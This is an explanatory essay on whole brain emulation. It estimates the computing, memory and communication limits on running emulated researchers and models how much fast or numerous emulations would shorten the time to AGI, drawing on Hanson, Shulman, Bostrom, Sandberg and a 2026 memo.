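# Fast whole brain emulation: how soon AGI would follow, and what the first group to have it would do

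## What emulation is and where the two questions came from

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that simulates a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Older texts call it an upload, an em or a bot. No human emulation exists in 2026, and designed AI, which engineers build without copying anyone's brain, is far more advanced.

The idea interests people who think about the future of AI because a program, unlike a brain, can be copied and can be run faster on a faster machine. Suppose a group had emulations of some good researchers and could run them at high speed. How soon would artificial general intelligence (AGI) follow, and what would the first group do with its lead? AGI here means a designed AI system, not a copied brain, that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people. A group's lead is how far ahead of its nearest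 rival it is in calendar time.

### From a brain to a program

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the procedure for general readers in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the connections between the cells and build a three-dimensional map. Programmers would then combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a large enough computer. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

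It is less clear how much detail the map must hold. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported an informal poll of the specialists who had met in Oxford the year before to discuss the subject. Most expected to need a model somewhere between one that tracks when each neuron fires and one that also tracks the cell's electrical state and chemical concentrations. To build it, they wanted scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

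A simulation of a brain has to give the right outputs, and an emulation also has to reach them by the same internal steps. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a brain has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with state X and rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f when the program's states are matched one-for-one with the brain's. Brains are very plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow and no program could meet this strict standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. A program that passed would drift from the original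 only in ways the original might have gone anyway.

Emulating a brain does not require knowing why it is clever. The economist Robin Hanson, writing in the magazine Extropy (1994), compared it to porting software, or moving a program to a new machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. For the brain, that language is the behaviour of cells and synapses. The comparison works only if there is some level of detail, coarser than atoms, below which the particulars don't matter to how the whole brain behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and accept that emulation is infeasible without it.

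They also rank the degrees of success. A model that shows generic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states, is near the bottom. One that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills ranks higher, followed by one that can perform all the tasks of some human job. Consciousness and personal identity come last. The arguments about AGI require neither, since they concern the work an emulation can do, whether or not it feels anything. But they do require an emulation that can learn. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical memo from 2026, most demonstrations so far hold the strengths of the connections fixed. Such a model may behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it cannot form a new memory, so it could not do research.

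### Designed AI and brain-like AI

*Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* contrasts emulation, which reuses the software that evolution has already produced, with designed AI, which requires somebody to invent intelligence anew. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky placed emulations in "the modified-human family" rather than the AI family. An emulated engineer would have ordinary human feelings, including resentment of exploitation, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone short of a superhuman intelligence could easily modify the underlying brain.

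Brain-like AI, often called neuromorphic AI, falls between the two. It borrows principles found in the brain without copying any one person. A brain-like system that could do nearly all human intellectual work would count as AGI, because somebody designed it. Bostrom expected work on emulation to contribute to brain-like AI before it produced even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. Today's AI models also run on what their makers call neural networks, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different despite the similar terminology.

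### Copies and clocks

Hanson had worked out much of what copying implies by 1994. An operator reads out the state of one emulation and writes it into a second machine. The two minds are identical at first and diverge as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or training and can start work immediately, so a group that has spent years teaching one emulation a rare skill can have as many workers with that skill as it has computers to run them on. In their 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman added that an operator could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and return to it when the running version tires.

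Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and calendar time is time in the outside world. The speed-up is the number of subjective hours an emulation experiences in one calendar hour. At a speed-up of 100, an emulated programmer who begins a ten-year project on 1 January finishes it around 6 February, with ten years of memories. If the programmer needs the result of a laboratory test that takes a calendar week, the wait lasts almost two subjective years. Hanson noted that ordinary computers would seem slower by the same factor. People in this debate have proposed speed-ups from about five to a million, depending on what they assume about hardware.

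Running more copies doesn't fully make up for a lack of speed, because only some problems can be divided well among many workers. A million copies running at normal human speed for a year do a million person-years of work, but none of them has had more than a year to think anything through.

Whether AGI follows "quickly" therefore depends on whether we measure calendar time or the emulations' subjective time. AGI might arrive a year after the first fast emulations, which would look very sudden to rivals and governments, even though the emulations that built it had experienced a century of work. Calendar time determines whether anyone outside can catch up or intervene, while subjective time has more to do with how much care the builders could take. When people ask how soon AGI would follow, they normally mean calendar time.

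"Accelerated emulation" is also ambiguous. It can mean running emulations faster than real time, which is the sense that matters for the two questions, or developing the technology sooner. A good deal of the literature is about developing it sooner, including the invitation to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), which mentions people who hoped to speed up emulation research because they had come to expect AGI earlier. That hope is relevant to the two questions because a programme to get emulation first could bring AGI first instead. Salamon and Shulman listed three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) and observed that all three also speed up brain-like AI.

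### How the questions arose

Hanson added an economic argument in a 1994 essay, that cheap copies of skilled workers would make the population of emulations explode and drive wages down. He wrote little about AGI because he set the scenario in a world where designing human-level AI had proved too hard.

AGI entered the argument in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating how fast AI could improve itself. Hanson posted a scenario in which many firms compete to build emulations, the leader is hardly more than a year ahead, and information leaks keep it from dominating. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, replied the same day that the first project could run copies of its own engineers on a lot of hardware and widen its lead over everyone else. In the comments, Shulman also asked something very close to the first question. He asked whether someone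 who could do a hundred years of study of the relevant work in eight hours, and then split into a million copies at a thousandfold speed-up, would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month.

A hundred years in eight hours is a speed-up of about 110,000 times. In the month that follows, each copy lives through about 83 years, so the million copies together complete about 83 million person-years. Hanson did not take up the challenge. He answered that his scenario assumed emulation without other forms of machine intelligence, and that he would need other posts to address the rest.

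Salamon and Shulman brought the two questions together in a talk at the AGI-11 conference. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, and MIRI (2014) later released the recording. They argued that a world with emulations could not stay as it was, because "if human researchers can design AGI, simulated humans can design AGI faster." They also said that the United States had been four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb, and that at a speed-up of 1,000, a lead of that length would give emulations four thousand subjective years to design safety measures.

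Whether to speed up emulation was a separate question, on which opinion varied. Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit also considered timing and tentatively concluded against accelerating the technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes its reasoning, which was that acceleration would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner. These positions are compatible, because one can think it safer for emulation to arrive before AGI and still doubt that accelerating emulation would produce that order.

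Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called the arrival of AGI in a world that already has emulations the "second transition". According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also argued that emulation would extend the front-runner's lead, so the leading group might develop AGI with little disturbance from others. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

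### What a "yes, quickly" needs

For AGI to follow soon after fast emulation, several things have to be true at once.

1. Emulation comes before AGI. Otherwise there is nothing left for the copied researchers to build.
2. The emulations are good enough to do research, which includes learning over long stretches of subjective time and staying sane.
3. They are fast or numerous, preferably both, at a price that the group can pay. Shulman's threshold was the point at which running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. Past that point, the limit is the group's hardware base, the total computing power it can use to run emulations. If the emulations can also make emulation cheaper, the same hardware goes further.
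4. Research effort is the main thing holding AGI back. Where researchers are mostly waiting for large computations or physical experiments, which run on calendar time, a speed-up buys much less.
5. The owners want AGI and set the emulations to work on it. A group that feared AGI could use the same workers to hold it back.

The second question, about what the first group would do, also assumes that the group does not lose its lead through leaks, theft or seizure by a government. With its lead intact, the group could sell or release the technology, keep it and manage the arrival of AGI, or try to take control.

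The first and fourth assumptions are in some tension. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, emulation comes first because designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest design tasks anyone has attempted. The emulated researchers would face that same task. The difficulty that makes emulation likely to come first also makes AGI likely to need a great deal of further work, so even a short wait might require a large speed-up. Shulman gave a partial answer in a 2008 comment. These researchers could experiment on working emulations to find out precisely how human minds work, which nobody designing AI has been able to do before. How much this would help is hard to say, because the appeal of emulation was that people could build it without understanding it.

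## How fast emulations could run, and how many there could be

A program that emulates a brain works in steps. At each step it calculates the new electrical state of every neuron, sends out signals from the neurons that have just fired, and updates the synapses, which are the junctions where one neuron acts on another. Then it moves its clock forward, often by a tenth of a millisecond, and starts again. With steps of that length, it has to complete 10,000 steps a second to run in real time, and a million a second to run 100 times faster.

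Most of the arithmetic goes into updating synapses, because a human brain has roughly 170 trillion of them and only about 86 billion neurons. If one synapse update takes eight arithmetic operations, updating all of them 10,000 times a second takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The machine also has to hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, move that state to the processors and back, and carry signals between thousands of chips. Any of these can be the bottleneck. A shortage of memory limits how many emulations a group can run, while slow communication limits how fast each one can run.

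### How much detail the program has to track

Nobody knew in 2008 how detailed the model had to be, and nobody knows now. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore set out eleven levels of detail and estimated the cost of most of them. These are five of the levels, with the memory and computing power that a real-time human emulation would need at each:

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
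|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| When each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of the cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Also concentrations of chemicals in each part | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The specialists Sandberg and Bostrom polled mostly favoured the three middle rows. Across those rows the memory requirement rises 125-fold and the computing requirement ten-million-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom could accept this uncertainty because they wanted a rough date, and a tenfold error moved it by only about five years. But a tenfold error in the computing each copy needs would also put an estimate of how many copies a group could run off by a factor of ten.

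*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) works out two reference cases. In the simple one, a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, each neuron adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away, and fires and resets when the total passes a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond. In the more detailed case, each neuron has five connected compartments, Hodgkin–Huxley equations track the ion channels that produce a spike, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

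They concluded that a single modern graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, could handle the brain of a worm or a fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a very large one, but xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the time, would be enough. Neither case is an upper bound on the computing needed, because some neuron models have hundreds of compartments and both cases leave out long-term learning.

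Raw processing power also gives too optimistic a picture, because brain simulation depends heavily on the parts of a computer that have improved least. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold and the links between chips 1.4-fold. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and El Capitan in the United States in 2024, processing power rose about 42,400-fold and memory capacity 540-fold.

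### The 2026 estimate, step by step

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the sceptical memo from 2026, makes the most explicit attempt to estimate what this would cost. It starts from the more detailed of the two cases and counts hardware in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is enough hardware to do the work of one H100.

1. The detailed case needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 is fastest at dense matrix multiplication, which brain simulation can't use. On its ordinary cores it manages 67 trillion operations a second, so the job takes about 209,000 chips.
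2. Each synapse occupies 16 bytes, and reading all of them 10,000 times a second means moving 27 million terabytes a second. Even if clever reuse of data cut this tenfold, it would take 900,000 chips to keep up.
3. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory, which comes to about 5,000 terabytes.
4. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so over 99.9% of synapse updates change nothing. The program can leave a synapse alone until a signal arrives and then work out in one go how its state has decayed. This "event-driven" method cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold. It speeds up the whole simulation only 10 to 50 times, because neurons still need an update at every step and GPUs are bad at fetching scattered bits of memory.
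5. Storing numbers in 16 bits where 32 are unnecessary halves the remaining arithmetic and brings memory down to about 3,500 terabytes.

By now the arithmetic needs only about 5,000 chips, but an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 3,500 terabytes takes about 40,000 of them. The last reduction comes from deleting the weakest synapses, which lowers the number to about 20,000 chips at 2,000 terabytes, or about 10,000 at 1,000 terabytes. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one emulation costs between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour, with a central figure of $40,000.

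The range therefore depends almost entirely on how many synapses an emulation can lose and still be the same person. Nobody has validated such pruning for biophysical brain simulations. The memo's main text mentions it as a possible further saving, but the appendix's central estimate already includes it. Without pruning, the price is $80,000. The author notes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished than the rest. The arithmetic holds up well enough as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but I would not rely on it for more precision.

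Much of the event-driven saving in step 4 comes from comparison with a program that updates every synapse at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom's formula for the computation required instead assumes a clock-driven program that updates only the neurons at each step and processes a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, it handles 10,000 arriving spikes a second. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the program also updates the neuron 10,000 times a second. On those numbers, a fully event-driven program is about as fast as this clock-driven one. NEST, a widely used simulator, already avoids updating this type of synapse at every step.

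### Why more chips buy little speed

A chip can't begin the next step until it receives data on which neurons on other chips fired during the last one, so all the chips have to finish each step together. At N times real time, each step can take at most 100/N microseconds.

In the memo's central case, each of the 20,000 chips simulates 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes about 11 microseconds per time step. At five times real time, a step can last at most 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 for synapses and communication. The neuron updates alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available at ten times real time, so the memo puts the maximum speed at about five times real time. The 11-microsecond figure is based on every chip working at its full theoretical rate, which is optimistic for a brain simulation, so the real maximum could be lower.

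Extra chips help less and less. Suppose the other 9 microseconds all go on communication. Doubling the number of chips halves the 11 microseconds but not the 9, so the speed-up rises from 5 to about 7. Ten times the original number of chips gives a speed-up of about 10, at five times the cost per subjective hour, and no number of chips gives a speed-up of more than 11. If engineers cut communication to one network round trip, or about a microsecond, the limit rises to 100, but reaching it would leave no time for computation.

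Participants in the early debate assumed much higher speed-ups, from 1,000 in Shulman's 2008 challenge up to a million. At a speed-up of 1,000, each step lasts 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, which is less than the length of a large data centre. At a speed-up of a million, light travels three centimetres per step.

Such speeds would not violate the laws of physics. Nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second at best, and light travels about three million times faster, so a sufficiently compact machine could in principle run vastly faster than a brain. But nobody has designed such a machine. Sandberg and Bostrom, writing in the same year as Shulman, expected early emulations to run close to real time.

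### The largest simulations so far

Even a fivefold speed-up is ambitious compared with existing simulations. Sandberg and Bostrom found that most simulations of their time ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, mainly, they thought, because researchers choose the size of a model to fill the computer they have. Their examples include runs by Eugene Izhikevich, by Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues, and by James Frye and colleagues. The largest human-scale run with a published speed came later, on a platform called the Digital Brain, which Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*.

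| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich (2005) | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues (2006) | 22 million | 11 billion | Blue Gene supercomputer | 5,942 |
| Frye and colleagues (2007) | 8 million | about 50 billion | 4,096 Blue Gene processors | 10 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

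Izhikevich's run had the most synapses, but the program did not store the connections between neurons. It regenerated them whenever it needed them, which would not work for copying a particular brain.

Lu and colleagues used integrate-and-fire neurons with an average of at most about 1,000 synapses each, whereas a human neuron can have 10,000. Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. The 2026 memo cites only the 119-second figure, but its own estimate assumes neurons fire one to five times a second, so the 65-second figure is the fairer comparison.

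The run also used less memory than an emulation would need. *Digital Twin Brain*, a description of the same simulation from 2023, gives the cluster's total GPU memory as 224 terabytes, less than five bytes per synapse. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) notes that the Digital Brain does not store information about individual synapses. Lu and colleagues estimated the wiring from MRI scans of one of the authors and drew the parameters from statistical distributions, so the simulation could not have contained that person's memories. It matched the broad pattern of the person's brain activity with a correlation of 0.93 at rest and 0.53 during a visual task.

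Getting from there to five times real time means running 325 to 600 times faster, while also simulating neurons in more detail and with learning switched on. Newer chips and event-driven code would provide some of that speedup, but how much is uncertain because no published benchmark covers event-driven communication across tens of thousands of GPUs.

Of two more recent projects, one aims for human scale and the other for detail. Futurism's *Computer Brain* describes a plan to simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cerebral cortex, on the supercomputer JUPITER. The team had shown that its network could scale to that size but had not yet done the full run. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that scientists there and at several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, including structure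 within cells, on the supercomputer Fugaku. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human.

### What could close the gap

The obvious first step in reducing the computation is to use simpler neuron models. In the figures that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, simulating a neuron for one millisecond takes 1,200 operations with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 13 with Izhikevich's simplified model, yet the simplified model reproduces slightly more of the firing patterns on their list. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the simplified model can need hundreds or thousands of operations when accuracy matters. Andregg (2023), in *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation*, suggested that emulating a brain may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough.

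If simulating a neuron took a hundredth of the computation, the 11 microseconds in the memo's central case would fall to about 0.1. Emulations could then run faster, up to the limit set by communication. The number of copies would hardly change, because the chips are needed to store synapses.

A longer time step would also help, but it would reduce accuracy. The Digital Brain calculates and exchanges spikes once per millisecond, which gives the network ten times as long as the memo allows. Lu and colleagues compared this with a step a thousand times finer and found errors of around 5% in the neurons' voltages after one second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs. That was acceptable for matching brain scans, but nobody knows whether it would be acceptable for an emulated researcher who has to think for subjective years. A less drastic option is to keep the short step within each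 chip and let distant chips exchange spikes less often, since real signals also take time to cross the brain.

Distillation would reduce the computation much further. Engineers would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a smaller neural network to do the same. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is several hundred times less than the memo's requirement after all its other reductions, and about what a single H100 delivers on the matrix arithmetic it does best.

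The smaller network might not learn enough to do research, which depends on how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years. The memo guesses that engineers could capture the next few seconds of a person's behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about this longer-term development. Recording one subjective year of the full emulation would cost $70 million at five times real time and $350 million at normal speed, and one year might not be enough.

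Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the likely failure with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. A network trained on the emulation's internal activity would have far more data than a diary provides. Still, it might only simulate the person, and its reliability on new problems would need testing. That may not matter much for building AGI, provided the network is still a good researcher.

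Special-purpose chips are the remaining option. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it and compute only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain's neuron count would take about 75 of these systems, and matching its synapse count would take about 1,300.

Analogue hardware comes closest to the speeds that people assumed in 2008. In BrainScaleS, which physicists at Heidelberg University developed, small electronic circuits behave like neurons directly, so no program has to step through equations. The first version ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, but one silicon wafer held only about 200,000 neurons and some 40 million synapses, so a human brain would take around four million wafers. Signals between wafers would also have to arrive about 10,000 times sooner than in a biological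 brain, which makes the communication problem even harder.

### Copies or speed

The memo projects that the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2026, based on chip production capacity, and 100 million a year later. A group with 1% of the 2026 total would have 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 20 emulations at 20,000 each.

If each copy runs at five times real time, the group gets 100 person-years of work per calendar year for about $7 billion. The entire world stock would support 2,000 copies, or 10,000 person-years of work per year. At these prices, memory limits the number of copies and communication limits their speed, so running fewer copies does little to make the rest faster.

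Now let the hardware per emulation fall a thousandfold, to 20 H100-equivalents, and suppose that new designs also remove the limit on speed. The group can then exchange copies for speed at a constant rate:

| Chips per copy at fivefold speed | Copies | Speed-up | Person-years per year | Calendar time for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 2 years |
| 20 | 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 | 2 years |
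| 20 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 5 weeks |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | under 4 days |
| 20 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | under an hour |

The last four rows give the same total amount of work. Among these, the rows near the top suit a group that needs many separate experiments analysed, and the rows near the bottom suit one that needs a single long chain of thought. In between, a hundred researchers at a speed-up of 1,000 could form a decent laboratory and would live through a decade in less than four days of outside time.

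Emulations become cheaper to run as hardware gets cheaper. At the memo's central figure, an hour of an emulation's work costs $8,000 to $40,000, depending on speed. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour the memo uses for a senior knowledge worker. Costs would have to fall by that factor to reach Shulman's threshold of undercutting human engineers. If they fell a thousandfold, an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8 to $40.

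Better programming alone is unlikely to produce the thousandfold fall. Twenty H100s have 1.6 terabytes of fast memory, which is less than a tenth of a bit for each of 170 trillion synapses, and the memo estimates that describing one synapse takes about 100 bits. Either the emulation must stop tracking individual synapses, as a distilled one would, or memory must become much cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that memory per dollar improved tenfold every 4.8 years. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over 14 years, unless the emulations find a way to speed it up.

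## How much fast copied researchers would shorten the time to AGI

Suppose a group wants AGI and can afford to run emulations of good researchers, either fast or in large numbers. If human researchers could design AGI given enough time, their emulations could do it in less calendar time. But faster thinking would make little difference if something else AGI requires, such as computing power for experiments, took long enough to obtain.

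Salamon and Shulman's 2011 instability argument doesn't establish how much sooner AGI would arrive. They concluded that a world with emulations ends either in AGI or in a "stable cessation of research", which requires only that emulated researchers be faster than human ones. The argument would hold even if emulations cut the wait for AGI from 200 years to 50, which is still a long time. Shulman's 2008 challenge about a million fast copies does give a timescale, one month, but that includes only the time spent thinking.

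### Thinking time and waiting time

Suppose a team of human researchers would need R years to build AGI. For a share w of that time they are waiting for things that run on calendar time, such as a large computation or a delivery of chips. The rest is thinking in a broad sense, which includes reading, writing code and arguing with colleagues. If the same team runs at a speed-up of s, the calendar time T is

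T = (1 − w)R/s + wR

The speed-up divides the thinking time and leaves the waiting time alone. For a project that would take people 20 years, the formula gives:

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of 5 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 years | 6.0 years | 6 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 0.22 years (11 weeks) | 0.2 years |

If waiting takes up 30% of research time, raising the speed-up from 5 to 1,000 brings AGI less than three years closer. If it takes up 1%, the same increase cuts the time to AGI from four years to eleven weeks. A speed-up of 5 is about the most that is possible on GPUs, according to the 2026 memo, and it leaves AGI years away in both cases.

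Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies it to research using a sealed chamber from a Japanese cartoon, in which two people live through a year while one day passes outside. The essay finds few uses for the chamber. A researcher inside who needs one missing part or one answer from a colleague may have to wait a year for it, and nobody outside the group is available to point out that the whole approach is wrong.

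Emulations would be better off. They could keep their internet connection, switch to another task during a delay, or slow down to real time when there was nothing to do. They also wouldn't age, so a long project would not use up their best years. This would make waiting less wasteful, but it wouldn't shorten a test that takes a calendar week.

I know of no good estimate of w for AI research, and the 30% and 1% in the table are illustrations. Timesheets would give too low a figure, because people do other useful work while their experiments run. If experiments and thinking fill the same ten hours of each day in a lab, its timesheets will show no waiting. At a speed-up of 1,000, the thinking would take 36 seconds and the experiments would still take ten hours. However, fast researchers might need fewer experiments, because they could spend subjective months planning each one and skip those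 whose results they could work out in advance.

### What extra copies add

Adding copies, like running them faster, shortens only the time spent thinking, and it does so less reliably. If N times as many researchers do N^λ times as much useful work, where λ is between 0 and 1, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − w)R/(sN^λ). If λ is 1, the copies never duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers do ten times as much useful work.

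With λ = 0.5 and a speed-up of 5, making the team a hundred times larger would shorten the 20-year project from 4.2 years to about seven months if 1% of the work is waiting. With 30% waiting, it would shorten the project only from 8.8 years to 6.3. A group that can't run its emulations very fast could make up for much of its lack of speed by running more of them, as long as it has the hardware and the research involves little waiting.

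If a group can trade copies for speed at a constant rate, extra speed helps more than extra copies. With λ at 0.5, 100 copies at a speed-up of 1,000 finish the thinking in about one-fourteenth of the time that 20,000 copies at a speed-up of 5 need on the same amount of hardware.

Nobody has measured λ for copied minds. Copies of one person would share that person's blind spots, which suggests a low value, but Salamon and Shulman expected them to have fewer coordination problems than a team of strangers, which suggests a higher one.

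Opinions about such returns differ enormously, as Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, showed by comparing self-improving minds to a nuclear reaction. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if it is above. Yudkowsky used k as a metaphor for how much further improvement each investment in better thinking makes possible, and described three positions:

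- With k below one, there is a "fizzle". The easy discoveries run out, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann do only logarithmically more work than one. If every doubling of the workforce adds the same fixed amount, a million copies add just twenty such amounts.
- With k slightly above one, AI speeds up economic growth gradually, because no single AI matters much beside an economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
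- With k far above one, there is an intelligence explosion, the position that Yudkowsky set out to defend.

Part of the argument for an explosion is that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains. History therefore has no example of people using the results of research to think faster, which emulations could do from the start. This is a reason to expect past growth rates to be a poor guide to what emulations could do, but it doesn't show how much a thousandfold speed-up would shorten the time to AGI.

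Computer chips offer at least one measured case of how research effort translates into progress. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with Patel, Shulman cited research on a period in which the computing power a dollar could buy rose a million-fold, while the workforce needed to keep the improvements coming grew 18-fold. The research got harder, but performance still grew far faster than the workforce, so progress did not fizzle out. No one knows whether designing minds resembles designing chips. Shulman also said that more researchers help only until some other input runs short.

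### When computers seem slow

Computing power is the input most likely to run short. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would wait almost 250 subjective years for a 90-day training run to finish. Even at five times human speed, the wait would be 15 months.

Salamon saw an advantage in having fast emulations do the research. In her 2011 abstract, she suggested that they would design AGI from deep theoretical understanding rather than by brute force, because they would have far more thinking available per unit of computing power. In the talk with Shulman, she connected this to Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. As computers get faster, people need less understanding to build something dangerous. The law would no longer hold for emulations, because they would speed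 up along with the computers they run on.

Since then, brute force has done very well. Companies make today's AI by training very large models on huge amounts of data, and in the process they learn some things that are hard to learn any other way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than from new algorithms. It adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. Fast researchers could improve the data by selecting it, checking it and writing some of it themselves. But if the benefit of a change appears only in a large training run, they would have to do that run to see it, unless they had a theory good enough to predict the result.

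Emulated researchers could rely on large training runs, which are already known to work, but they might then spend most of the calendar time waiting for machines. Or they could look for a theory that makes most of the large experiments unnecessary. Nobody has such a theory, and an estimate of 20 years to AGI extrapolated from progress with large training runs is little help in predicting how long it would take to find one. A thousand subjective years might be more than enough, or the search might never succeed.

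The problem is less severe because cheap fast emulation requires very good hardware, which would also speed up experiments. Suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper and the group spends what a lab spends now. A training run that now takes 90 days would take a little over two hours, provided that engineers could spread it over a thousand times as many processors. To emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans, those two hours would feel like about 90 days, as long as the wait is for human researchers today. The calendar time spent waiting for experiments would therefore fall by about the same factor as the time spent thinking.

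That holds for experiments of today's size. If AGI needs training runs a thousand times larger, each run again takes 90 calendar days. The group also has to divide its chips between emulated researchers and experiments. In the memo's central case, one emulation occupies 20,000 chips that could otherwise be training models.

### Hanson's long era and its short calendar

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) did not expect AGI to arrive soon after emulations. He judged from the AI field's past rate of progress that designed AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrived, leaving a substantial era in which emulated workers were in high demand. Brains would still be so poorly understood that nobody could usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks.

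Hanson also thinks speed is overrated as a source of growth. In the book, the economy grows fast mainly because factories can make workers as quickly as other equipment, and innovation matters less than it does now. In AI research, the second half of the progress toward AGI would probably be harder than the first, since people in any field tend to take the easy gains early.

An example from the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky supports the same conclusion. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart understood that people could use computers to build better tools for improving computers. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never pulled far ahead of everyone else, and in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community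 of builders and users. A few hundred emulations in a data centre could become a large community by copying themselves, but outside users would still react to their tools at ordinary human speed.

Extrapolating from the foraging, farming and industrial eras, Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two by the calendar, with an economy that doubles in less than a month. The typical emulation in the book runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it could live through one or two thousand subjective years in that time. Hanson doesn't predict that AGI would end the era. But even if AGI arrived only at the end, people outside would see it within about two years of the start, so Hanson's "substantial era" and Shulman's rapid arrival could both be right.

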